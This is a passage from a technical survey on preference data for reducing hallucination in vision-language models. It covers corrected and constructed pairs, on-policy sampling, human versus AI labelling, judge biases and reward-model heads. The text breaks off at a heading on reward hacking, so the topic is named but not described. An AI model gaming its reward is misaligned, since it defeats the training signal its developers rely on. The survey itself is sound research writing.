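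$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|,$$

and set $\gamma$ to 5. Dividing by $N$ keeps long answers from scoring differently just because they are long. Suppose an answer has 64 tokens and 4 of them belong to corrections. Without the extra weight they would make up 6 per cent of the total. With it they make up 20 parts in 80, or 25 per cent.

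The finished model hallucinated in 12.2 per cent of its responses on Object HalBench, against 50.5 per cent for Muffin. In a human evaluation of 146 answers, which covered all kinds of hallucination, the rate fell from 74.7 to 55.5 per cent. Besides training on the corrections, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a collection of questions about photos with short answers written by people. That fine-tuning alone lowered the rate in the human evaluation to 65.1 per cent, so it accounts for half of the drop.

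| Share of answers with a hallucination, in per cent | Muffin | VQAv2 fine-tuning only | VQAv2 and ordinary DPO | VQAv2 and weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 33.6 | 34.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Positions | 16.4 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Numbers | 26.0 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| All kinds | 74.7 | 65.1 | 57.5 | 55.5 |

VQAv2 accounted for most of the improvement on numbers, but all of the improvement on objects and positions came with the preference pairs. The evidence for the weighted loss is much weaker. Its overall advantage over ordinary DPO is two points, or about three of the 146 answers, and it did worse on numbers. Yu and colleagues also stopped cropping training images at random, because a crop can cut out an object that the accompanying text mentions. When they restored the cropping, the overall rate rose to 59.6 per cent, so removing it mattered at least as much as the weighting.

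A model seems to learn more from each correction than from each ranking. The model reached about the same hallucination rate with 200 corrections as with 2,200 ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF.

In theory, then, hand-corrected pairs are the best available, because the two answers differ in almost nothing but $Y_p$. RLAIF-V tested this by training LLaVA 1.5 7B on three kinds of pair, using prompts from the RLHF-V dataset. Before training, the model hallucinated in 54.5 per cent of responses on Object HalBench and correctly answered 73.5 per cent of the yes-or-no questions on AMBER, another hallucination test.

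| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Responses with a hallucination, Object HalBench | Accuracy, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from LLaVA 1.5 | Sampled from LLaVA 1.5 | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Corrected by a person | Sampled from LLaVA 1.5 | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| Corrected by a person | The same answer before correction | 28.5% | 76.4% |

In RLAIF-V, replacing the chosen answers with human-corrected ones made those answers more accurate, but the model trained on the new pairs hallucinated two and a half times as often. The paper suggests that shallow bias may be the cause. The rejected answer in each pair came from LLaVA, while the chosen one came from a different model and was corrected by a person, so style alone is enough to tell them apart.

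That can't explain the last row, where the two answers share nearly all their wording. The researchers attribute that result to the hallucinations in the RLHF-V dataset, which come from only a few models and have little in common with LLaVA's. A pair can isolate the preferred behaviour almost perfectly and still correct a mistake the policy would not have made. The original RLHF-V experiments hint at the same problem, since RLHF-V's data and method lowered the hallucination rate of an earlier LLaVA by only 5.9 per cent of its starting value.

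### Writing mistakes into good answers

Constructing the rejected answer takes less work, because good answers already exist in large numbers. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces POVID, which takes 17,000 examples from LLaVA's fine-tuning data and uses the existing answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V then rewrites each answer to make it wrong. For descriptions, it adds objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, changes the relationships between objects, or changes attributes such as colour. For reasoning questions, it puts errors into the reasoning and changes the conclusion only if the errors require it.

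One picture shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. The rejected description also gives the men fishing poles, which aren't in the picture but are the kind of object a model tends to add because they are common in boats. Most of the surrounding text is the same in both descriptions, so there are few incidental differences in wording.

Bias is harder to rule out because GPT-4V edited every rejected answer and none of the chosen ones. A reward model can therefore learn to recognise patterns in GPT-4V's editing instead of the errors. The chosen answers are not fully reliable either, since GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the images.

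Zhou and colleagues added a second stage because the policy might not make the same mistakes as GPT-4V. During training, they added noise to the image and recorded the word to which the policy assigned the highest probability at each point in the chosen answer. After "There are a knife and", a model given a barely recognizable photo may rank "fork" above the correct "plate", because knives and forks go together in its training data, but with too much noise it ranks "pixel" highest.

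Both stages helped in the original paper's tests. The share of LLaVA 1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 66.8 per cent to 39.6 with GPT-4V's mistakes alone, to 50.4 with the noisy images alone, and to 31.8 with both. Other groups found much smaller effects when they tested the published model. RLAIF-V reports a hallucination rate of 48.1 per cent on Object HalBench, against 54.5 before this training, and people who checked the model's answers found hallucinations about as often as before. Different prompts and test images may explain some of the gap, but the method is not very useful if most of its benefit disappears when the prompts change.

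### Hiding the image from the model

Amirloo and colleagues found two faults in the noisy-image stage. The right amount of noise varies from image to image, and because the method replaces one token at a time, it can change half of a noun phrase and leave nonsense that the policy would never have produced. Their alternative, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), also uses the policy to produce the rejected answer, but generates whole stretches of text instead of replacing single tokens.

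BDHS first hides most of the image from the model. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the image's vectors, and the model can use a vector only if its number is at least 0.99, which leaves one in a hundred on average. Because the model sees so little of the image, it fills in whatever usually appears in such scenes. Leaving a few vectors visible makes the invented details more realistic.

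BDHS keeps the invented text close to the chosen answer by cutting each sentence of that answer at a random point and having the model complete it. Given "Three cups stand beside", the model might continue with "a plate of biscuits". The next sentence starts again from the original text, not from the invented biscuits, so the two answers diverge within sentences but match again at the start of each one. If an answer begins with "yes" or "no", BDHS swaps the word half the time, because that word makes the rest of a short answer easy to guess.

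Finally, BDHS checks how similar the two answers are. A separate model turns them into vectors, and if their cosine similarity is above 0.97, meaning they are nearly equivalent, BDHS generates a new version. After five attempts, it lets the model answer freely with the image still masked.

This check can detect that two answers differ but not that one of them is wrong. "Three cups stand beside each other" is a different answer that might also be true, yet it would go into the data as rejected. The check could also discard a good pair, because changing "three" to "four" in a long description may hardly affect the similarity.

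The table compares versions of LLaVA 1.6 7B, each trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from a different source. Recall is the share of an image's labelled objects that a full description mentions.

| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge sees the image | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback: ranked answers from many models | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
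| RLHF-V: mistakes corrected by people | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| POVID: mistakes written by GPT-4V | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
| BDHS: mistakes made with the image hidden | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 75.6 |

RLHF-V's corrections gave the best MMHal-Bench score but made the model less helpful, and its descriptions mentioned fewer objects. BDHS made the descriptions fuller but left the MMHal-Bench score at the untrained model's level. Most of these rows also differ in their prompts and images, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of how the answers were produced. The last two rows allow that comparison because they share prompts and chosen answers. The model's own mistakes gave better results than GPT-4V's on three of the four measures, and producing them required no outside model. When BDHS generated new rejected answers as the policy changed, the MMHal-Bench score also rose, to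 2.99, slightly above POVID's.

### Changing the prompts and the chosen answers

Amirloo and colleagues first replaced VLFeedback's rejected answers with corrupted copies. They then varied the other two components one at a time, again using 5,000 pairs and the same starting model.

The researchers first replaced VLFeedback's varied prompts with ones already used in the model's supervised fine-tuning. The LLaVA-Bench score barely changed, from 86.7 to 86.6, while POPE rose from 85.6 to 87.6 and MMHal-Bench fell from 3.33 to 2.96. The researchers suggest that longer answers may explain the fall, since recall rose at the same time. New prompts brought no clear benefit, so developers can reuse the images and questions they already have.

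The next experiment changed which model wrote the chosen answers. One version used only GPT-4V's answers, and the other used only those of LLaVA 1.5 7B, a weaker model than the one being trained. LLaVA's answers worked just as well. Training on them gave nearly the same MMHal-Bench score as training on GPT-4V's (3.01 against 3.02) and higher scores on LLaVA-Bench (88.6 against 86.8), POPE (87.5 against 86.8) and MM-Vet (42.2 against 40.1).

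So these pairs can help without a better writer to copy, but the benefit still depends on some selection. The LLaVA answers used were those GPT-4V had ranked best for their prompts, and GPT-4 wrote the mistakes in the rejected copies. Amirloo and colleagues argue that ordinary users' thumbs-up ratings could be used to select the answers instead. When they used BDHS rather than GPT-4 to produce the mistakes, the scores dropped slightly, to 2.87 on MMHal-Bench and 86.7 on LLaVA-Bench, but stayed well above those of the untrained model.

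The weaker model, LLaVA 1.5, may also have done so well because it is a predecessor of the model in training. Its answers, unlike GPT-4V's, probably resemble what that model would write itself.

### Using the policy's own mistakes

Work from 2025 onwards has emphasized the importance of responses resembling the policy's own. Data is on-policy if the policy would plausibly generate it, and off-policy otherwise. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that this property explains most of the differences between methods. POVID's rejected answers contain mistakes that the policy doesn't make, and RLHF-V's chosen answers contain corrections that it would rarely write. RLAIF-V avoids both problems by sampling all its responses from the policy, though its chosen answers may still contain hallucinations.

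They claim that DPO can "never" teach an answer whose probability under the reference model is near zero. The KL penalty rules out an answer only if that probability is exactly zero, but their account of the training is more convincing. DPO scales each pair's update by the factor $\sigma(r(y_l) - r(y_w))$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin $r(y_w) - r(y_l)$ grows. Suppose training raises a chosen answer's probability from 1 in $10^{20}$ to 1 in 10,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, that alone makes the margin 3.7 and shrinks the factor to about 0.025. The pair then has little further effect on training, although the policy would still almost never give the chosen answer.

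Yang and colleagues make the corrections on-policy before DPO begins. GPT-4V corrects the policy's answers with as few changes as possible, and supervised fine-tuning on the corrected and reference answers makes them more probable under the policy. The fine-tuned model is both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO. They compared this method with DPO alone on the same 4,800 examples.

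| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Responses with a hallucination, AMBER | Responses with a hallucination, Object HalBench | Objects covered, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 55.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 52.8% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 47.9% |

Fine-tuning and DPO work about equally well separately, and together they halve what remains after either one alone. The descriptions also cover fewer objects after DPO, with or without fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has become more cautious and leaves out ambiguous details.

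Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, show why a rejected answer should contain a mistake that the policy actually makes. Suppose the correct answer is "three cups" and the policy's most likely mistake is "four cups", but the rejected answer in the data is "five cups". Making "five" less probable frees some probability for other words, and most of it goes to the word that was already most likely, "four". As a result, "four" can gain on "three". Their derivation does not cover the word that the pair directly trains, so a chosen answer containing "three" can still help.

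One method addresses hallucinations in the chosen answers. It samples several answers per prompt and uses a classifier, guided by the correct answer, to estimate how likely each one is to contain a hallucination. The acceptable answer with the lowest estimate becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the highest becomes the rejected one. Prompts whose samples are all clean or all faulty are dropped. After several rounds, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate had fallen from its starting level by 50.8 per cent on MMHal-Bench and 79.5 per cent on Object HalBench.

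The filter also removes prompts for which every sampled response is wrong, though these are where the policy most needs correcting. If the policy describes the cups correctly 2 per cent of the time, eight samples will include a correct description only 15 per cent of the time, and the prompt will produce no pair the other 85 per cent. An outside correction would supply the missing answer, which is a good reason to combine the two approaches, as Yang and colleagues do.

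Results from other groups also suggest that on-policy data is less essential than these two papers imply. RLAIF-V reports that when four other models were trained on pairs sampled from OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, hallucinations fell in all of them, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. Amirloo and colleagues compared POVID's fixed pairs with pairs sampled from the policy during training and ranked by a larger model. The fixed pairs did better on POPE (88.1 against 86.5) and MMHal-Bench (3.07 against 2.94), while the policy's own pairs did better on LLaVA-Bench (82.6 against 78.6). A random mixture of the two scored about as well as the better source on each benchmark (88.0, 3.10 and 82.8). On RLHF-V's prompts, however, the policy's own pairs were better on POPE and much better on LLaVA-Bench, and the mixture added little.

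More recent constructed pairs contain mistakes closer to those the policy really makes. *Re-Align* (2025) describes earlier methods as choosing between corrections, which are good but expensive, and corruptions, which are cheap but often unrealistic. It uses image retrieval to get more natural mistakes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), the policy itself inserts the mistakes into the rejected answers over several rounds of training. *VaPR* (2025) uses hard negatives, which are rejected answers that are difficult to tell from the chosen ones.

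*Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026), from Meta AI, applies this idea to a much larger model, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The rejected answers are good answers with small alterations, targeting partly hidden objects, hard-to-read text and left-right distinctions, where such models are known to fail. Some questions contain a false premise, such as asking about a car in a garage that has none. For these, the chosen answer challenges the premise and the rejected one accepts it. Xu also lengthened the chosen answers and paired them with equally detailed wrong ones, so that length would not distinguish the two.

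After the model was trained on roughly 50,000 to 120,000 such pairs, GPT-4o judged its answers better than the earlier version's in 32.9 per cent of 839 comparisons and worse in 24.7 per cent. With two other models as judges, it led by 7.2 and 6.2 points. The result shows that carefully targeted constructed pairs still help a large model. Xu did not train the same model on its own sampled answers, so it is unclear whether sampling would have helped more.

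## Getting labels from people and from models

To form a preference pair, a judge decides which of two answers is better. The judge can be a person or another model, and labels from a model are called AI feedback. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while model labels are cheap but can repeat the same mistake across thousands of pairs.

### A human process: MM-RLHF

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe one of the most thorough human labelling projects for vision-language models. They started with more than 10 million questions, most of them about images, and reduced these to about 30,000. To keep the selection varied, they sorted the images into 100 clusters by similarity and sampled from every cluster. They also raised the share of long-answer image questions from 12 to 40 per cent. The final set includes 4,235 questions about videos and 1,999 about safety.

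Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each question about an image, and three models answered each question about a video. More than 50 annotators then spent two months judging the answers. An annotator scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics and wrote down the reasons, which were later used to train a reward model. The annotator then ranked all the answers and explained the ranking. A person therefore decided how to weigh the criteria in each case, whereas VLFeedback averages the scores. Eight specialists checked the work periodically, and annotators redid any poor work.

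If all the answers are equally bad, the annotator writes a correct one, which becomes the chosen answer. If all are equally good, the annotator puts a deliberate mistake into one of them, which becomes the rejected answer. Writing a correct answer keeps prompts that every model gets wrong in the dataset, where ranking alone can't correct the errors. The deliberate mistakes are probably less valuable, since the policy might never make them.

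Without ties, the rankings would have produced about 167,000 pairs. The dataset has just over 120,000, and ties probably account for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues give two average times for annotating a question with long answers, six minutes and more than eight. At those rates, the 9,575 questions of this kind took annotators roughly 950 to 1,300 hours.

### An AI process: VLFeedback

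Li and colleagues used GPT-4V for the same job. They collected 82,400 prompts about 67,000 images, ranging from everyday photos to medical scans and logos, and had at least four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answer each prompt. GPT-4V received the image, the prompt, four answers and the scoring guides in a single request, and returned a score and a short reason for every answer on every criterion. Comparing the answers' average scores produced 399,400 pairs.

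Putting everything into one request kept the cost to about $0.004 per prompt, or roughly $330 for the whole dataset. Li and colleagues put this at about 1/45 of the cost of human labels, but their table lists LLaVA-RLHF's human labels at $0.50 per sample, which would make it 1/125.

Low cost matters if a model needs a lot of pairs. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from 2023, on different fractions of VLFeedback, fractions below a fifth barely changed its performance. Its MM-Vet score rose from 45.1 with a fifth of the data to 49.9 with all of it. But a fifth of VLFeedback is about 80,000 pairs, and RLHF-V reduced hallucinations with 1,400 hand-corrected answers, so this threshold reflects VLFeedback more than preference data in general.

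GPT-4V was one of the 12 models in the pool, so it graded its own answers. It gave them an average of 4.70, while the next best model got 3.95. To test whether the labels reflected only a preference for GPT-4V's answers or for long ones, Li and colleagues replaced them with two simple rules. Labels that always chose GPT-4V's answer lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's score on the perception half of MME from 1,439 to 1,210, and labels that always chose the longest answer lowered it to 1,334. The real labels raised it to 1,540. GPT-4V may still have favoured its own style, but its scores clearly contained other information too.

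### What agreement with people measures

Li and colleagues also had people judge 200 of the pairs, using the same guide as GPT-4V. GPT-4V agreed with a person 76 per cent of the time, the same rate as between two people. On 200 pairs from the red-teaming prompts, which try to provoke unsafe answers, GPT-4V agreed with a person 71 per cent of the time, and two people agreed 69 per cent of the time. With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of about six points. Li and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V can reliably stand in for human annotators.

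Equal agreement doesn't make the two kinds of label interchangeable, however. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each person finds it with probability $p$, and that people make their mistakes independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.76,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.86$. If GPT-4V's mistakes are also independent of people's, it too must be right 86 per cent of the time. But three people who vote will be right more often, with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.95$. Asking GPT-4V three times won't help if it makes the same mistake each time. In training, people's scattered mistakes mostly average out over many pairs, while a model's consistent ones become part of what the policy learns.

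Two of the disagreements that Li and colleagues print, the pairs about the wall clock and the calf, look like consistent mistakes of this kind. GPT-4V failed to detect a clock that all the annotators could see. The answer that denied the clock was there became the chosen one and the correct answer became the rejected one, so this pair trains a model to deny objects that are in the image. In the other pair, GPT-4V preferred a long, rambling description of the photo to the short answer that mentioned a calf. It detected that the description wrongly called the photo black and white, but still gave it 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. All the annotators preferred the short answer, partly because the long one mentioned ear tags that weren't there. Li and colleagues warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers.

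Using several different models as judges may not work as well as adding people. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compares three current models with human annotators on 60 pairs of generated images. Two models agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time, and two people only 54 per cent. But the models' majority vote matched the people's majority poorly, with a kappa of 0.15 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement). The best single model reached 0.30, so the vote did worse than that model alone. These models evidently share a standard that differs from the human one.

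Most of that difference concerned ties. The human majority called 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while the models' majority called only 5 about the same. When people did pick a winner, the models picked the same one in 22 of 30 cases. People also disagree about what counts as a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) has people compare pairs of answers, and in 63 per cent of their disagreements one person called a tie and another picked a winner. A labeller that hardly ever declares a tie will turn many pairs of about equal quality into training pairs. Requiring a minimum difference in score, as rDPO does, should remove some of them.

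### Checking one claim at a time

For RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues made the judge's task easier. GPT-4V was expensive, and open models were poor at grading a whole answer, which may contain a dozen statements of which one is wrong. So they never asked for a grade. Their method has four steps:

1. A small language model splits the answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
2. The same kind of model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question.
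3. A vision-language model receives the image and one question at a time. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.
4. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims, and the answer with the higher score in a pair becomes the chosen one.

Take the three descriptions of the cups from earlier. A is "Three cups stand beside a closed laptop", B has four cups and an open laptop, and C has three cups and an open laptop. The labeller's probabilities might look like this:

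| Claim | Appears in | "Yes" | "No" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are three cups. | A, C | 0.80 | 0.15 | Accepted |
| There are four cups. | B | 0.30 | 0.65 | Rejected |
| The laptop is closed. | A | 0.75 | 0.20 | Accepted |
| The laptop is open. | B, C | 0.10 | 0.85 | Rejected |
| The cups are beside the laptop. | A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.05 | Accepted |

A scores 0, C scores −1 and B scores −2. All three pairs are usable, but Yu and colleagues randomly chose at most two per prompt to reduce the amount of training.

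The method handles one common weakness well, a labeller's tendency to say "yes". If the labeller accepts both claims about the laptop, A and C tie at 0 and produce no pair, so the mistake reduces the amount of data but creates no false label. If the labeller gets both questions wrong, C beats A and the label is false.

Counting the rejected claims works better than taking their percentage. C has one false claim out of three, or 33 per cent. A long description with two false claims out of ten has 20 per cent, so it would beat C under a percentage rule despite having more false claims. When Yu and colleagues tried both rules, people agreed with 96.7 per cent of the pairs based on counts and 83.3 per cent of those based on percentages. On Object HalBench, the model trained on count-based pairs hallucinated in 13.3 per cent of its responses, compared with 27.1 per cent for the model trained on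 percentage-based pairs.

A separate experiment compared claim-by-claim labels with other kinds by training LLaVA 1.5 7B on the same amount of data for each kind. Before this training, the model hallucinated in 54.5 per cent of its responses.

| Labels | Pairs that people agreed with | Responses with a hallucination, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
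| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, one overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V's scores in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training on overall scores from the same labeller produced almost no improvement. The comparison slightly favours the claim-by-claim method, because the prompt for overall scores asked about helpfulness as well as trustworthiness, while the test measures only hallucination. The VLFeedback row differs in its answers as well as its labels, so we can't conclude from it that claim-by-claim checking beats GPT-4V. These agreement figures also aren't comparable with the 76 per cent for GPT-4V above, because Yu and colleagues counted a person as agreeing whenever they judged the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one, which counts ties as agreement.

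After its four rounds of training, LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated less often than LLaVA-NeXT 34B, the model that had labelled its data. The labeller's rate was about two points higher on Object HalBench, at 12.6 per cent, and about nine points higher when people checked a broader set of answers, at 53.4 per cent. OmniLMM 12B improved even when trained on its own labels for its own answers. Its rate fell from 19.4 to 4.5 per cent on Object HalBench and from 52.7 to 35.6 per cent in the human check, where GPT-4V's rate was 45.9 per cent. This is possible because checking one claim is easier than writing a long description without a mistake, and training transfers some of the accuracy of the checking to the writing.

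These labels reward only the absence of false claims. Yu and colleagues also compared answers with GPT-4V's on a test of their own, where a score of 50 means level with GPT-4V. The trained OmniLMM beat GPT-4V on trustworthiness, with 58.1, but was far behind it overall, with 28.3. Its overall score had been 18.5 before training, so the labels hadn't made the model less useful. Collecting the data for the 7-billion-parameter model took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, eight times as long as the training.

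### The case for human annotators

Zhang and colleagues argue that models don't label well enough. They say that answers often differ in small details that models can't perceive closely enough, and that models can't give professional-grade scores or sound reasons for a ranking. In one of their examples, several long descriptions of a numbered diagram of a fish each mislabel a part or refer to a number that isn't in the picture, yet GPT-4o described two of them as clear and accurate.

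Their measurements support this argument less than the example does. On 170 pairs from MM-RLHF, GPT-4o picked the human choice 74 per cent of the time. It did best on long answers (95 per cent) and worst on short ones (56 per cent). If fine differences in long text were the main obstacle, it should have done worst on the long answers. The test has only ten questions of each type, so the gap could be partly luck. Zhang and colleagues also treat the human ranking as correct by definition and don't report how often their annotators agreed.

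Their point about faulty questions is stronger. In one example, the models were asked for the latitude of a township with a population of 24 and more than a certain area of water, but no row in the table meets both conditions. The models gave a latitude anyway, and GPT-4o, the judge, ranked the one it considered the closest match first. The annotator rejected them all and wrote "None". Another question was which of two colours is darker, with only "yes" and "no" as options, and GPT-4o again picked a winner. A judge told to rank answers will do so even when the question makes no sense, and the policy then learns to answer questions it should challenge.

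Training results don't show whether human or model labels are better, because neither group changed only the labeller. Zhang and colleagues found that their human-labelled pairs raised a model's average on four tests from 72.2 to 75.0, while pairs ranked by their reward model raised it to 73.9, but the answers in the human-labelled pairs also came from stronger models. Li and colleagues trained one model on RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections and another on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback. The human data reduced hallucinations but lowered scores on MM-Vet and on the reasoning half of MME, while the AI-labelled data improved perception and MM-Vet. They attribute the difference to RLHF-V's narrow range of tasks.

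### How well current models judge

Studies of judges newer than GPT-4V and GPT-4o have found that judges often decide from the text and make little use of the image, a problem that neither side of the original dispute identified. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy fell when the image was removed. On a standard set of human preferences, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5 to 65.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 66.9 to 64.9 per cent.

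The judges mostly preferred the answer that offered more information. One example pairs a photo of a park bench with a question about the park's name. One answer is that the name isn't visible, which is correct, and the other gives an invented name, supposedly carved on the bench. The judge chose the invented name, though the same model, when given the question directly, answered that the image didn't show the park's name. GPT-4o was 59 points more accurate when the more informative answer was the right one than when it was the wrong one. Making the two answers equally long reduced this gap only to 45 points, so correcting for length, as many datasets do, leaves most of the bias in place. Zou and colleagues add that the more informative answer was the worse one in only 32 per cent of these pairs. When they raised that share to half, the judges' accuracy dropped to about 55 per cent, barely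 better than guessing.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated failures to perceive from failures to use what the model had perceived. They changed one visual detail in a correct answer, such as a colour or a count, and left its reasoning intact. Flex-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, failed to prefer the original in 23.5 per cent of cases. When they asked it about the detail directly, it was wrong again in 9.4 per cent of all cases, but in the other 14.1 per cent it answered correctly despite having misjudged the pair. More than half of the errors therefore came from the way the judging task was set up. This helps to explain why RLAIF-V's labels were much better than overall scores, since RLAIF-V also uses direct questions, in yes-or-no form.

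*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the widest test of current judges. It gave 14 models an image, a question and one answer, and asked whether the answer was correct, then repeated the test with a plausible explanation added to each answer. Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4 per cent of the wrong answers on average. This fell to 29.7 per cent with a plain justification and 28.6 per cent with a step-by-step rationale. Arguments written to be persuasive, using 41 different techniques, did not lower the rate any further than the plain justification did.

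Explanations also made the judges reject fewer correct answers, 12.6 per cent instead of 23.3 with the plain justification. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, $d'$, from its general readiness to accept, $c$. If $R_w$ and $R_r$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that it rejects, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

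$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\big].$$

With the average rates above, adding the explanations raises $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges became much more willing to accept any answer but hardly better at telling which answers they should accept.

Explanations can make a judge more lenient towards wrong answers, which matters most in a preference pair when only one answer has an explanation. If both do, the judge may become more lenient towards both and still rank them correctly. But suppose an image shows three cups, and the answers to "How many cups are there?" are "Three" and "Four: two on the left, one by the laptop and one behind it." Here the explanation helps only the wrong answer. This effect on pairs is an inference, because Cai and colleagues had their judges rate answers one at a time. They found that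 explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by the equivalent of 0.8 to 1.5 points out of ten.

Their questions were difficult, which partly explains the low rejection rates. On a set of easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2 per cent of the time, they rejected 84 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation and 77 per cent with a persuasive one. The explanations affected open models more than proprietary ones. Two of the proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a second dataset.

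Current models do much better on narrow claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.2, judged whether individual claims were supported. They agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95 per cent of claims and with another on 80 to 90 per cent. The two annotators agreed with each other on 88 per cent of the claims they both labelled. Some narrow tasks are still hard for models, however. In *SketchVLM* (2026), people who rated lines drawn on images agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.84), but a model judge agreed with them only moderately and missed errors such as a path that cuts through a maze wall.

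Zhang and colleagues were therefore right to distrust models' overall verdicts, and that distrust is still warranted for most current judges. But people don't have to do all the labelling, because a model can check most factual claims about as reliably as a person, at a tiny fraction of the cost, if it gets them one at a time and without the surrounding text. Annotators' time is better spent on faulty questions, on close calls and on checking samples of the model's labels for recurring mistakes.

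Developers can also improve the judge. Zou and colleagues had it use the image to write a corrected version of the answers, then compare each answer with that version, which raised accuracy by up to 9.8 per cent. Cai and colleagues told judges to decide conservatively, which increased the rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average. The instruction helped one model by 23 points but slightly harmed another, so developers need to test such instructions on the model that will do the labelling. Park and colleagues reduced Flex-Judge's error rate from 23.5 to 14.3 per cent by training it on answers with a single altered detail.

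Training a model too narrowly can make it a worse judge. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to judge single images, for instance as safe or unsafe, and then asked them to pick the safer of two. The model scored 73.1 out of 100 before this training. A copy trained by supervised fine-tuning scored 49.4, while one trained by reinforcement learning, which had to reason before giving a verdict, scored 82.2. A judge that does well on single items may therefore label pairs poorly.

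## Training and testing a reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy generates, and there are often hundreds of thousands of answers. People can't score that many, and a judge model that writes out each verdict would be slow. Developers can instead use their existing labels to train a reward model, which scores any answer in a single pass.

### From hidden state to score

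A language model represents each token as a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. The result is the token's hidden state, which an output layer normally turns into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a linear head, a list of weights $w$ that turns the hidden state $h$ into one number:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y).$$

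They usually take $h$ from the answer's last token. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the image, the prompt and the whole answer. In Molmo2-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, a hidden state has 2,560 numbers, so a linear head needs only 2,560 weights. Training on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss sets these weights and usually adjusts the language model too.

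The design of the head makes little difference. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on Molmo2-4B. Averaged over six benchmarks, a linear head scored 64.0 and a small two-layer network 64.8. Averaging the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, instead of using only the last token's, gave 64.6. The choice of layer can matter more, at least when the rest of the model stays frozen. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gained 5.8 points by taking hidden states from six layers below the top of a 4-billion-parameter model. The top layers may be too specialised in choosing the next token.

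A reward model that scores each answer separately can't favour whichever answer comes first, as judges comparing two answers often do. The judge trained in *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) initially chose the first of two answers about twice as often as the second, although the correct choices were balanced between the two positions. But a reward model's score comes without a reason, so a developer can't easily tell whether a high score reflects accuracy, length or something else.

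### LLaVA-RLHF and reward hacking

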